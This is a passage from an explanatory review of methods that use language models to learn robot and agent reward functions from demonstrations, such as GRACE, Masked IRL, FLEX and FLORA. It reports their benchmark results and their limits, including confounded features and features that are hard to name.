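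On 20 levels of BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles, GRACE needed at most eight expert trajectories per level to produce a reward program that ranked all the expert states in the test data above the negative ones. Policies trained on these rewards often did as well as policies trained on the true reward. On a level where the agent must go to a red ball, GRACE's policy always succeeded, while GAIL's succeeded 35% of the time even with 2,000 demonstrations. GRACE had an advantage in this comparison because its programs read an array that labels every object, while GAIL's discriminator used images.

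Perfect separation did not always give a useful reward. On a new level that required opening a matching door, GRACE's policy succeeded 35% of the time, while a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 79% of the time. On other tasks, Sapora and colleagues found that a correct reward can give too little guidance during the task, and that asking the language model to reshape it helps.

The choice of negatives can also make them too easy to separate from expert trajectories. In the Android phone tasks, the expert trajectories came from the clock app and the negatives from other apps, such as the calculator. A program could separate them by checking only which app was open, unless the model also moved the early states of successful trajectories into the negative set, as the method allows.

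GRACE can add the trajectories of newly trained policies to its negative examples, much as guided cost learning does with its samples. Sapora and colleagues did this for four simulated walking robots. GRACE scored 5,707 on Ant, slightly above GAIL's 5,521 with 200 demonstrations, but its score of 5,809 on the humanoid was below GAIL's 6,521. The researchers suspect that the language model reasons poorly about long lists of numbers. Each robot's reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

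### Marking what doesn't matter

A language model can also narrow an existing list. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, paired each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o sees the instruction and a description of the robot's state, which consists of 19 numbers. It returns a mask m, with a 1 for each number that matters and a 0 for each that doesn't. A neural network then learns the reward from the demonstrations, with an added penalty for depending on irrelevant numbers:

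Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with entry j changed) − r(s)|

The change is a random amount between 0 and 1. Suppose the courier says "I keep off the grass" and the model marks shade as irrelevant. If a reward function gives +0.75 per shaded cell, changing the shade value changes the reward by 0.375 on average, and the function is penalized. A reward function that instead gives negative reward for lawn cells does not change. Both functions fit every trip through the old town equally well, so the choice between them depends on what the courier said.

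Hwang and colleagues also tried setting the irrelevant numbers to zero. This worked poorly with GPT-4o's masks, probably because one wrong 0 in a mask removes a number the reward depends on. With the penalty, strong evidence from the demonstrations can still outweigh such a mistake.

If the instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", another model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points to infer what the person was avoiding. It found the right meaning 76.4% of the time. In the table, precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that are marked.

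| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Vague, then clarified | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers marked relevant were irrelevant, so some spurious features could still enter the reward. Still, a network that received the same instructions without masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations, on average, to rank trajectories as accurately as Masked IRL. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the trajectories chosen by Masked IRL lost 44.8% less true reward than those chosen by the network without masks. With perfect masks, they lost 59.4% less.

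*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a method that both adds and removes features. When a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add a feature for distance to the laptop, generalise it to all electronics and remove a feature about a bowl. FLEX then learns the feature weights from demonstrations. On small grids, ALGAE scored a perfect 1.00 when the task required only a new feature, but 0.59 when it required generalising an existing one. The paper reports that FLEX consistently earned higher rewards than other ways of editing features. However, because FLEX removes features outright, it may be as vulnerable to a wrong mask as the version that Hwang and colleagues rejected.

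### Plausible features that the demonstrator ignores

Suppose the courier actually walks route A for the shade. A language model would probably still propose lawn, and lawn would pass refitting because it explains the old town perfectly. ALGAE's comparison on the true features wouldn't reveal the error either, since the learner and the courier take the same route there. But in the second yard, the learner would choose the sunny route D and the courier the shady route E. When features are confounded, the language model's prior determines which one is chosen, and the demonstrations can't correct a wrong choice.

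The experiments with ALGAE barely test unusual preferences. They include irrelevant objects, but the hidden preferences are all sensible, such as avoiding a stove. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model's prior matches the person's preferences. Hwang and colleagues simulated stranger preferences, including keeping a mug close to a laptop, but described them to the model in its instructions. Most of these studies used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. A newer model might make fewer mistakes in naming and coding features, but it still couldn't infer from the old town alone that this courier is unusual.

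Naming a feature lets a person reject it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot explains in plain language which features it is unsure about before it requests more demonstrations. A robot could similarly explain a feature that a language model has just proposed.

### Features without a common name

All the features in ALGAE's simulations have short names, such as distance to the laptop. The feature in the watering task is harder to name, because the right height depends on what the person demonstrated, but it is still a distance between two named objects. A more difficult test would be a feature like the one Bobu and colleagues taught with traces, whose value is high above either of two objects and lower between them.

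Code can express a feature that has no name. ELEMENTAL succeeded on hand tasks that are hard to describe in words, which suggests that a model can find useful measurements without a good verbal description. However, the demonstrators were policies trained on rewards that engineers had written, so the experiments don't show whether a model could find something that a person senses but can't explain, such as what makes a robot's movement comfortable.

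### From a name to a measurement

A robot can use a feature such as "distance to the laptop" only if it can locate the laptop. In most of these experiments, the state already contained the positions of the relevant objects. GRACE's reward functions for phone tasks took a structured description of the screen as input instead of its pixels, and Sapora and colleagues name high-dimensional input as a key limitation. ALGAE's test on Spot did use real cameras, with separate vision software to find and label the objects. The researchers also restricted the robot to safe positions in case the learned reward was badly wrong.

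In FLORA, the method introduced in *Beyond Pixels*, a person or an object detector first marks the relevant regions, such as the gripper and a box, in one reference image per type of task. Vision software finds the same regions at the start of each new attempt and tracks points on them in three dimensions. A language model writes a program that computes progress from these points, and a numerical search sets the program's thresholds and weights. Rewards learned from five demonstrations per task also worked, without retraining, after changes to the objects, their positions and the camera's viewpoint.

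FLORA uses the program's output only for shaping, to supplement a separate signal of task success. A badly chosen feature may therefore slow learning, but in theory it doesn't change the best policy. This protection requires the success signal, which a learner inferring a person's goal from demonstrations doesn't have.
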